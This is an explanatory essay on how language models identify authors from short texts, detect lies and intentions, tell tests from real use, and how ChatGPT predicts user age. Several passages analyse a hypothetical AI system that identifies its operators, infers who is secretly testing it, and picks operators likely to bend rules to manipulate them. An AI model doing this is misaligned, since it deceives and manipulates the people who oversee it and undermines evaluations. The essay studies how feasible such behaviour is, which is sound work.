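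These scores are remarkably high for a question with no answer options, although the texts narrow the field, since very few people review machine-learning papers. A reader who knew that the author was one of the 3,342 ICML reviewers would need less than 12 bits of information to identify them, compared with 33 bits to identify one person among everyone on Earth. Nobody told the models about that group, but they could infer something close to it from the first paragraph of the review.

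Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, so the gap between the two columns opened quickly. Fable 5.2 also ran at a higher reasoning setting, which let it think longer before answering. That probably explains little of the gap, because raising Opus 5.5 to the same setting hardly changed its accuracy in a separate test on Reddit comments.

A model might name an author just by knowing who works on a topic. To test this, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of the paper under review and asked who had reviewed it. It was right for 2% of the reviews, compared with 28% when it read the review. Both figures exclude reviews that detection software labelled as AI-written. Topic is a much stronger clue to who wrote a paper. For 34 new papers, Opus 5.5 named a co-author 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the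 full text.

Reviewers sometimes reveal their identity by citing their own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews contained such a citation, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of them, compared with 17% of the others.

Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of a review from *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence. The reviewer mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and made a specialist point about whether economic growth makes countries happier. The spelling was British, and the model described the syntax as faintly non-native. No single clue would identify the reviewer, but few people fit all of them. Combining them could therefore lead to the right name, though the model may not have reached its answer this way.

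### Familiar authors

The 31% average for Reddit hides large differences between users.

| User's posts and comments in that forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 named the right account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The most active users also contributed more of the test comments. When every user counts equally, the average falls from 31% to 24%. The comments came from 32 forums, most of them technical or academic, and the results varied widely between them. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 79% of comments in r/cpp, a forum about the programming language C++, and for 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may collect more text from programming forums because it helps their models write code.

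Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads. It named the author of only 3 of the 71 stories by writers with no Goodreads profile.

Outsiders can't inspect what these models read in training. To estimate this, the researchers showed a model only a name and asked how well it knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but correctly identified who wrote 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 40 of the 71 stories by writers it rated as at least moderately familiar, but only 1 of the 135 by other writers. On Reddit, these ratings were a better predictor of success than the number of posts.

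Fable 5.2 tended to recognise an ICML reviewer's reviews more often if the reviewer's name appeared often near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text, with a correlation of 0.31. Academic standing was a much weaker predictor. The reviewer's number of papers and number of citations had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.11, respectively, with how often the model recognised their reviews.

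A model tends to recognise some people consistently and others never, depending on how familiar it is with them. Fable 5.2 read the same Reddit comments five times. It was right all five times for 25% of the comments, wrong all five times for 63%, and inconsistent for the other 12%. The average accuracy therefore describes few individual writers. A model may recognise one writer from almost any long post and a colleague from none.

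### Length, effort and disguise

Fable 5.2 scored 13.8% (4 of 29) on stories under 500 words and 43.3% (13 of 30) on those over 4,000. These samples are small, and the longer stories may also have had better-known authors. The volunteers' unpublished reviews showed a similar difference. Fable 5.2 recognised 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, the much shorter summaries that a senior reviewer writes. All the meta-reviews came from two people, so this comparison is also rough.

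Each Reddit comment had at least 200 words, eight times as many as the request to redo the Q3 chart. Longer comments usually contain more clues, and the researchers had picked forums where people write at length. The 31% figure is therefore probably far too high for a typical work message, even one by someone familiar to the model.

Extra reasoning helps most with authors who are slightly familiar to the model. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar, its accuracy rose from about 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to roughly 40% at the highest (the paper gives both 38% and 44%), though this group had only 19 accounts. On very familiar accounts it scored about 90% at every setting, and on unfamiliar ones it scored zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%. Extra reasoning seems to help a model retrieve information that it doesn't recall immediately.

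An author can try to hide by having an AI rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to make each author's style harder to recognise while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the unpublished reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit, but only from 35% to 31% on papers, where the subject matter reveals more about who wrote the text. Of 34 stories by very familiar authors, Opus 5.5 recognised 32 before rewriting and about 28 afterwards. The researchers didn't test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, and it might well identify more of their authors.

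Having an AI write the whole text may hide its author better. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the journal reviews that detection software labelled human-written and under 4% of those labelled AI-written. The two groups of reviewers may differ in other ways, but an operator who lets a chatbot draft their instructions probably leaves fewer traces of their own style.

### Matching whole profiles

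A system that can search may still find an author whom no model recognises. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a system can connect two records of the same person. Most of the tests used a person's whole posting history, so the results apply much more to the record an operator accumulates than to a single message.

In one test, the researchers took 987 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts on the technology forum. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system then had to match each LinkedIn profile to one of about 89,000 forum accounts, or decline to answer. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, it found about 55% of the people, and at 99% it found 45%. An older method that compared lists of facts such as employers,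 cities and programming languages found 0.1% at either level.

Adding candidate accounts made people only somewhat harder to identify. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, and Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million. One reason for the slow decline is that identifying someone among 89 times as many candidates takes only about 6.5 more bits of information. Someone who has spent years discussing their job, town and hobbies has probably revealed far more than that.

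People who post less are much harder to match. Another test split each of 9,781 Reddit users' comments into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from smaller film forums, and kept only their opinions of particular films. At 90% precision, the system matched 8.5% of users. It matched 3% of those who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A third test compared Reddit users' comments from before and after a one-year gap. These profiles could contain hundreds of comments on any subject, and the system matched about a third of users at 99% precision.

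The study's test most like an operator talking to an AI system used interviews in which scientists told a chatbot about their work. Anthropic had published 125 of these transcripts with some details removed. The researchers gave 33 of them, in which people discussed their past research, to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 11 people. The researchers had no answer key, but judged nine of the names correct and found that the other two didn't fit the transcripts. Published research leaves a public record that matches what a scientist would say about it in an interview, and most jobs leave no comparable record.

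The people in the LinkedIn test may also be easier to find than most, since they had chosen to link their accounts and presumably weren't trying to hide. The researchers acknowledge this, so they put more weight on how rarely the system names the wrong person than on how many people it finds.

### When most people have no match

In the main tests, every person had a matching account somewhere among the candidates. Outside a test, many people have no second account, or none that the system can reach. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

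Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the chance that a match exists. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people with a match for whom the system finds the right one. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of those people for whom it picks the wrong one. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom it still names somebody. The fraction divides correct answers by all answers.

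Suppose a system finds the right match for 50% of the people who have one and picks a wrong match for 5% of them. It also names somebody for 5% of the people who have no match. The table shows what happens with 10,000 people in each case.

| Chance that a match exists | Right answers | Wrong person, although a match exists | Somebody named, although no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
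| 100% | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 250 | 250 | 83% |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 495 | 9% |

The system performs equally well in all three rows, but in the last row about ten of every eleven names it gives are wrong. A system that can decline to answer can avoid many of these errors by naming an author only when it is very confident, but how well this works depends on how confident it can be.

Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of their system could still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. This estimate is uncertain because the test was small. To reach 90% precision, the system would have to name somebody for no more than about one in a million of the people without a match. The test included only about 5,000 such people, so the system must have made no errors among them. It might also have made none if its true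 error rate were as high as one in 1,700, and precision would then be about 1.5%.

On the public texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. They included about four fifths of all its correct answers, and only about 7% of the remaining answers were right. Only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. The confidence stated by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese open model, was a much worse guide to its accuracy, averaging 43% when only 5% of its answers were right.

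But Fable 5.2 recognised who wrote 27% of those texts. At a company where it could recognise only 10 of 1,000 operators, it would name about 8 of those 10 with at least 25% confidence, if its confidence worked as it did in the study. About 3.3% of all its answers in the study were wrong but given with at least that much confidence, and at the same rate it would give about 33 operators the wrong name. Only a fifth of its confident answers would be right. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since some of the study's confident mistakes may have involved authors whom the model partly recognised. A reader could also require more than 25% confidence. But the 87% depends on who is in the sample, so it shouldn't be applied to a workforce of people who rarely publish.

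### Writers who test themselves

Months before these results for Fable 5.2, writers had begun pasting their own drafts into an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving it 125 words of her unpublished column about a television series. Opus 4.7 named her as the author, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

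Piper had turned off the features that let Claude remember a user. She got the same answer through the API, a direct connection to the model for programmers, and a friend got it on his computer. The model also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had never published a film review, so the model wasn't just matching her to her usual subjects. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to name her.

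In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the Finnish AI researcher Olli Järviniemi gave the model a shorter text. It consisted of two of his chat messages, translated from Finnish and about 45 words in total, plus a line saying that the writer was testing whether language models could identify him. Over 30 runs, Opus 4.7 named him 12 times and Kaj Sotala, another Finn who writes on the forum LessWrong, 17 times.

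The two messages total only 45 words, but one mentions a list of Finns and both are about getting Claude to identify writers. Few Finns do that, and fewer still have written enough online for a model to have learned about them. The model mainly had to choose between two of them, and it chose the wrong one more often than the right one.

Rauno Arike, an Estonian who writes on the same forum, tried the test with his own messages and found that small changes greatly affected the result. Opus 4.7 named him in 7 of 10 runs with one pair of messages, the only pair that mentioned the AI safety training programme MATS. With two other pairs, it named him once in 10 runs and usually guessed a different Estonian.

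Style seems to help somewhat in identifying an author. When Järviniemi gradually shortened a 500-word text on the philosophy of science, removing one awkwardly built sentence reduced the model's correct answers from 6 in 12 to none. With so few runs, this is suggestive at best.

The people who run such tests on themselves are the most likely to be named, because they write a great deal online, often about AI, and belong to a circle whose members the model readily names. Järviniemi also gave Opus 4.7 a sentence with almost no information, about a topic that had come up in a conversation with the writer's mother. When the model did guess, its most common answer appeared to be Scott Alexander. If Scott Alexander had run that test on himself, the result would have looked like a striking success.

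Something similar may have helped Piper. One reader of The Argument suggested that the model might associate her with this guessing game, since she has long tried it on new models. Her own checks give the idea some support. When she pasted in messages by a friend who has published little, the model guessed Piper and another mutual friend instead. Since it sometimes names her for other people's writing, her successes would be more informative if someone measured how often it does so. But a default guess can't easily explain why it got so many of her own texts right, in such different genres.

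Other people who tried the test got mixed results. Some minor bloggers were surprised that Opus 4.7 could identify them, but at least one writer found that it succeeded only when the topic made the author obvious. Its successor, Opus 4.8, often refused to guess or failed to identify writers whom Opus 4.7 had named.

Part of the confusion may come from how people ask. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments, chosen to include many by familiar users, in several ways. It named the right account 181 times when given the study's detailed prompt through the API. When asked a one-line question through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it got 22 right and declined to answer most of the rest, usually explaining that a wrong guess could harm someone. A writer who tried only the second method might conclude that the model can't recognise people. Refusing withholds the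 name from the person who asked, but doesn't remove any information the model has about the author.

A self-test can prove that a model is able to name somebody from 125 words. It can't show how many people that applies to, because writers choose whether to run the test and whether to publish the result. The larger study avoids this problem by scoring every text in each collection. It confirms that a model can recognize an author from a single text, but mostly for people whose writing was in its training data.

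### A short text as a key

To guess an attribute from a text, a model needs evidence of that attribute in it, but it can identify the author if the text sets them apart from other people. A few paragraphs about C++ may contain nothing about the writer's politics, temper or fears. If they are enough to name the writer, though, the model can draw on everything else it has read by or about that person, perhaps including a bitter essay about a former employer. How much it can infer then depends on what those other records contain.

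Identifying the author can greatly increase how much an AI can infer about them. Guesses from ordinary text have yielded about 0.07 bits per personality trait. By the same formula, GPT-4's ratings of public figures in the study by Cao and Kosinski come to 0.6 to 1 bit, around ten times as much. The comparison favors the second method, because most people have no public reputation to measure. But it suggests why a name could be more useful to a manipulator than a close reading of the message.

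Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and a forum, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then showed it each comment separately and asked who had written it. For accounts that the model had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it named the imitated user from at least one of the two imitations in 74 of 166 cases. It never did so for accounts that met neither condition. Because the model was judging its own work, a human reader might not find the imitations convincing. But they must have contained something specific to each user, which the model can only have got from memory.

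If Opus 4.7 mistakes Järviniemi for Sotala, anything it recalls about Sotala's opinions could mislead it. But a wrong name can still help a manipulator, because it can reveal the author's group. Järviniemi and Sotala share a country, a forum and a set of interests, and the model's guesses about Piper's friend were people in the friend's own circle.

None of these tests shows a model identifying its user on its own initiative. Piper writes that Claude knows exactly who it is talking to within a few exchanges, but in her tests she had asked it to name the author. Fable 5.2 needed a lot of reasoning to recognise a half-familiar author. It might never do that much reasoning when asked to fix a chart, but a system looking for a way to influence its operator could decide to do it.

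Most people have published too little for a model to have a stored record that it can match to their writing. Piper found that AI didn't name her friends who had little public work. A system with web access can identify more people, but it still needs to find a record of the person's writing and have enough text to match to it.

Some operators, such as an office manager who approves purchases that an AI system proposes, may have published nothing. The engineers and researchers who test and supervise advanced AI systems are more likely to have written papers, blogged, argued on programming forums and reviewed for conferences such as ICML. They resemble the people in these studies far more closely than the general public does, so the high scores may apply to them quite well when they write at length. Deleting their old posts wouldn't remove what existing models have already learned from those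 posts.

Many AI systems at work won't need to recognise anyone's writing, because the operator has logged in. In an early trial run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text the account holder had written, and they withheld account details from the models in nearly all later tests. An operator's employer may supply the same information with every message. The system then has the name before it reads the text, and the only remaining question is how much it knows or can find out about that person.

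## Reading intent when the thing sought is rare

An AI system can learn from a login who its operator is, but not what the operator wants that day. Someone who approved every purchase on Monday may decide on Thursday to check whether the system pads its invoices. A person's age and politics barely change in a week, so old messages are better evidence of those than of what the person intends now.

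Most intentions are easy to infer because people state them. Someone who asks for a corrected chart before standup wants their purpose to be clear, and a chatbot must be able to follow such requests to be useful. A manipulator would be more interested in whether an operator is secretly checking the system's honesty, or would bend a rule if they had a good excuse. These are harder to infer, because an operator running a secret check has a reason to hide it, and one who has not yet been offered an excuse may not know what they would do.

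This makes ground truth scarce. A plan that someone dropped usually leaves no trace. Researchers have therefore mostly studied cases where they can find out the answer: lies they instructed people to tell, acts that hospitals and death registers record, and conversations they know are tests of an AI model.

### Lies in written statements

*Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction?* (2017) defines a false intention as an action that someone claims they will perform but doesn't mean to. For about half a century, research on lying dealt only with past events. The first study of false intentions appeared around 2011, so most of the evidence is about other kinds of lies.

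People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, since people tend to believe what they hear. Knowing what to look for may not help much. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) found that people with accurate beliefs about the verbal signs of lying rated true statements as slightly more credible, but did not rate false statements as less credible.

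To judge whether a statement is true, trained analysts sometimes use a checklist of features that are more common in accounts of real experiences, such as unexpected complications or an admission of forgetting something. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) shows that the most widely used checklist separates true statements from lies badly, even on an optimistic estimate of its power. An analyst who wants to catch 95% of lies must also call 75% of true statements lies, and one who is willing to misjudge only 1% of true statements will catch fewer than 9% of lies.

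Software detects lies better than unaided people do. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results for 3,653 models from 25 years of research. Average accuracy was 74.4% when half the statements were lies. That is close to the roughly 70% that earlier reviews reported for methods in which people code statements by hand, and Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70–75%.

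The limit on accuracy may come from the research rather than from the texts. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, and 42% were about fake reviews. Accuracy dropped by about five points on average when researchers tested a model on a dataset it wasn't trained on. In some cases, a model that could detect false opinions did no better than chance on false intentions.

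Large language models scored about one point lower than simple statistical methods in this analysis. Researchers had mostly prompted the models without training them for the task. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the analysis leaves out the newest models.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave GPT-4o some labelled examples and then asked it to judge transcripts and reviews.

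| Statements | Source of the right answers | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony in real trials | Mostly the verdict | 79.6% |
| Hotel reviews | Real reviews from travel sites, fakes from paid writers | 74.5% |
| Descriptions of people the speaker liked or disliked | Researchers told the speaker when to lie | 55.7% |

GPT-4o scored highest where the answers it was scored against are most doubtful. Defendants' testimony counted as deceptive if they were found guilty, so GPT-4o could do well by predicting verdicts. On the hotel reviews, it could do well by noticing differences between people who had stayed somewhere and people paid to write, whether or not those differences have anything to do with lying. The descriptions largely avoid both problems, and GPT-4o was not far above chance on them.

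Newer models have not done clearly better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. The prompts were based on seven theories of deception. The models called 88% of the statements true when given a theory that stresses how honest people usually are, but only 32% when given one in which liars avoid details that others could check. Yet average accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for every theory. The prompts mainly changed how often the models called a statement a lie, and did little to help them tell lies from truths.

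The same problem was more extreme in an earlier experiment, which used recordings rather than text. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that the AI judges caught 85.8% of the lies but recognised only 19.5% of the truths, because they judged most statements to be lies. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports that the best result in that series of twelve studies was 57.7%. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

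### Lies about plans

Researchers studying false intentions usually assign them to participants. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions* (2018), some participants described their real weekend plans, while others had to lie about an activity they had been assigned. Brennen and Magnussen describe a later experiment of this type, in which some participants wrote about the most important thing they planned to do in the coming week. Others were assigned those activities and wrote false accounts of how they would carry them out. A program judged 69% of the statements correctly, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its decisions.

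The program may have relied on concrete detail. *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023) found that people describing real plans more often said when, where and how they would carry them out, while people describing false plans gave more reasons for them.

A liar with a good cover story can supply specifics too. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) had some participants plan to install a virus on a network computer and others plan to install a presentation program. Someone working for the researchers stopped each person on the way and asked about their plans, including questions they probably hadn't prepared for. Those planning to install the virus gave a cover story, while the others told the truth. Neither human coders nor software found any difference in how plausible or detailed the two groups' answers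 were.

This experiment comes closest to the case of an operator with a hidden purpose, but intent may still have been easier to detect in it, because the participants with the virus had to lie. An operator who asks for a corrected chart to see how the system handles criticism may also want the chart, in which case the request contains no lie to detect.

### Bayes' rule

Most lie-detection experiments use about as many lies as truths. Outside the laboratory, most people tell the truth most of the time, according to studies cited in *In their own words* (2023). Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of the statements belong to one group, the average model is right 83.6% of the time, while always naming the larger group would be right 90% of the time.

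Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person has an intention once a reader has flagged them:

P(I|F) = P(F|I) × P(I) / [P(F|I) × P(I) + P(F|not I) × P(not I)]

I means the person has the intention, and F means the reader flags them. P(I) is the base rate, P(F|I) is the share of people with the intention the reader catches, and P(F|not I) is the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The result is the reader's precision. The formula for matching profiles to accounts uses the same rule, with an extra term for choosing the wrong match.

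Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 intends to sabotage a project. A reader catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is far better than anything the lie-detection studies found. Among 100,000 people, the results would be:

| | Intends sabotage | Doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

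Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are right, or about 1.8%. In the formula, that is 0.9 × 0.001 divided by (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999). The reader flags about 55 innocent people for every guilty one, so a flagged person is probably innocent even though the reader catches 90% of saboteurs.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any reading, the odds that a person intends sabotage are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of saboteurs flagged divided by the share of other people flagged:

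odds after a flag = odds before × P(F|I) / P(F|not I)

Here the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 999. The flag is good evidence, since it makes sabotage about 18 times as likely as before, but sabotage was so unlikely to begin with that the flag is still almost certainly wrong. For flags to be right more often than wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 999. For the AI judges that called nearly everyone a liar, the ratio was 85.8 / 80.5, or about 1.07, so their accusations were almost no evidence of lying at any base rate.

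### Predicting suicide and self-harm

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on predicting rare acts. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or official registers rather than anything the person had written. The outcome data are unusually reliable because they come from hospitals and death registers instead of people's own reports.

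The algorithms' flags were right 6% of the time for suicide and 16–17% of the time for self-harm that led to hospital treatment. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms also missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. Most likelihood ratios were reasonable, with averages between 6.5 and 9.9. The table shows the share of flags that would be right at a likelihood ratio of 10 for groups with different base rates.

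| Outcome within a year | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Even exceptionally strong evidence can be too weak to predict a very rare event reliably. One algorithm for predicting suicide within 90 days was tested on a sample of about 3.75 million from American mental health clinics. It had a likelihood ratio of more than 850, but only 14% of its flags were right because the base rate was roughly 1 in 5,000.

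Some studies report much higher precision because of how the researchers chose the participants. In a Turkish study of 218 people, 45% had attempted suicide and the rest were healthy volunteers. About 84% of the algorithm's flags were right. At the same likelihood ratio of 6.2, about 9% would be right in a general population where 1.5% of people harm themselves in a year. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (2024) found that precision averaged 41% across 46 studies of suicidal thoughts or acts, but ranged from 2% to 100%. Differences in how common these outcomes were probably explain much of the range.

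Records of past treatment are obviously connected to later self-harm. A few lines about a spreadsheet usually have a much weaker connection to their author's secret intentions, so a reader of work messages would probably do worse at the same base rate.

### Telling tests from real use

A language model also has to infer a hidden purpose when it judges whether a conversation is a test. Researchers can check these judgments reliably because they know where each conversation came from.

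In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The best score on a similar 2025 benchmark was 0.83. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher.

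If a model's ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, scores of 0.76 and 0.89 correspond to about 69% and 81% accuracy on each group. These accuracies are better than the recent results for lies. However, many of the tests were short questions with exam-style answers, which look unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. Recognizing that a colleague's ordinary request is secretly a test would be harder.

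AUROC doesn't depend on how common tests are, but precision does. Tests made up 55% of this collection, so if a model correctly classified 81% of the tests and 81% of the other conversations, about 84% of the conversations it labeled as tests would be tests. If only one conversation in 100 were a test, that share would fall to about 4%.

### One operator in fifty

A manipulator would look for something less rare than sabotage. Suppose that 1 operator in 50 would bend a rule when an AI system gave them a plausible reason, and that the system reads messages from 1,000 operators. It correctly judges 80% of the 20 rule-benders and 80% of the 980 others. It therefore picks 16 rule-benders and 196 people who would refuse, so about 7.5% of the people it picks would bend a rule.

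The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. The first two are the average accuracies from the 2026 study of language models and from the analysis of 25 years of lie detection. Both measure a different skill from reading hidden intentions, so they are only a rough guide to how accurately someone might do that.

| Accuracy on each group | Rule-benders picked, out of 20 | Others picked, out of 980 | Share of picks that are right |
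|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6% | 11 | 445 | 2.4% |
| 74.4% | 15 | 251 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 95% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |

A superhuman reader might reach the lower rows, but only if the messages contain the evidence.

The system could also use a stricter threshold, so that a larger share of its picks were correct. If the checklist for analysing statements worked as well for rule-benders as it is supposed to for liars, then at the setting that catches 95% of them, about 2.5% of the people picked would be rule-benders, barely above the 2% base rate. At the strict setting, which catches at most 9% of them, about 15% of the people picked would be rule-benders. The strict setting would find only one or two of the 20 rule-benders, but one may be enough for a manipulator.

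### Second looks and cheap mistakes

The system can improve on its first guess with more evidence. If it is 80% accurate, picking out an operator raises the odds that they would bend the rule from 1:49 to 4:49. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, raises the odds to 16:49, or about 25%, and a third raises them to 64:49, or about 57%. The system would then have narrowed 1,000 operators down to about 18, of whom 10 would bend the rule. It would have missed the other 10 rule-benders.

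More messages from the same person are often not independent evidence, because they repeat the same misleading signal. Evidence of another kind is worth more. An operator who jokes about red tape in every email may still follow every rule. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B kept taking the women who asked ChatGPT about Linux for men, however much of their history it processed.

Brennen and Magnussen reach a similar conclusion about police interviews. In the method they consider most promising, interviewers let suspects talk freely before gradually introducing the evidence. In experiments with staged crimes, guilty participants contradicted the evidence more often under this method than when they learned of it early. Innocent participants sometimes contradicted it too, so a contradiction was a reason to investigate further, not proof of guilt.

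An AI system used at work may have comparable evidence in calendars, earlier messages and approval logs. If an operator has repeatedly approved purchases without the required form, that is probably better evidence of their attitude to rules than the tone of a message. Much of the increase in the odds would then come from their past actions, and little from the few lines that first drew attention to them.

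Hospitals have considered a two-stage approach as well, in which an algorithm flags patients and a clinician then assesses them. Spittal and colleagues think the algorithms are too inaccurate even for that, partly because a low score could leave someone without help they need. They also describe a simulation in which contacting and following up with flagged patients could be cost-effective with an algorithm that caught only 17% of those at risk and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. False alarms were affordable there because an unneeded phone call costs little, far less than a stay in a psychiatric hospital.

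A manipulator has no duty to the people it misses, so low recall matters less to it than to a hospital. Low precision may not matter much either. Of the 212 operators the system picked, 16 were rule-benders, while a random 212 would include about four. Most of the picks were wrong, but each was still almost four times as likely to be a rule-bender as an operator chosen at random.

How useful that is depends on how much a failed approach harms the manipulator compared with how much a success benefits it. If every rule-bender agrees when approached and everyone else refuses, approaching the 212 means about 12 failures for each success. Approaching the remaining 788 means 196 failures for each success, because only four of them would agree. If the benefit of one success is less than the harm from 12 failures, the manipulator does best to approach none of these operators. If the benefit is greater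 than the harm from 196 failures, it does best to approach everybody and needn't read their messages first. Guessing intent at 80% accuracy changes the best choice only when the benefit falls between those two figures.

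## What deployed chatbots infer about their users

Chatbot companies also have to weigh two kinds of error when they estimate which users are under 18. If the system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult loses some features until they prove their age, but a teenager mistaken for an adult may see sexual or violent material.

### Estimating who is under 18

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long an account has existed, the times of day its owner is active, how they use it over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they talk about. Neither document explains how much each signal counts, but several don't depend on the wording of any message. For example, inactivity during school hours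 is a clue to a user's age.

OpenAI's age prediction system only has to estimate whether a user is under 18. Its estimate can override the birth date the user entered. It can also change, so an adult's account may switch to the teen version after months of ordinary use. When the system isn't confident or lacks information, OpenAI defaults to the teen version. Adults can then verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. After that, OpenAI stops predicting their age.

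None of these documents gives an error rate. While planning the system, OpenAI conceded that "even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age". The most specific figure comes secondhand from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that could mean 12 million minors misclassified, though teenagers who give their true age don't depend on the prediction. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) mentions an error rate above 10% as one of OpenAI's concerns before the company dropped its plans for erotic chat. Futurism reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times its system performs "in line with industry standards".

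TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who ended up in teen mode. The evidence of ChatGPT mistaking adults for teenagers consists of complaints, which can't show how common the error is.

Without knowing how often the system mistakes adults for minors, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often a "teen" label is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system flags 88 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people, about a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults. If it flags 12% of the adults, the flagged adults outnumber the flagged minors by 108 to 88. Using the teen version whenever the system is unsure protects more minors, but it also flags more adults.

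OpenAI may hold years of a user's messages, yet it lets users submit a selfie to correct its prediction of whether they are under 18. The prediction is difficult partly because two classmates aged 17 and 18 can write almost identical messages about the same exam, so even an ideal reader would misclassify some of them. New accounts also have little message history. A company with so many users needs a way to correct even rare mistakes, so the selfie check doesn't prove that the predictions are poor. But OpenAI evidently doesn't rely on even a long history to determine whether every user is an adult.

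### When only the conversation is available

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky ask how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age. A logged-out user has no account history, so OpenAI has little besides the conversation from which to estimate their age.

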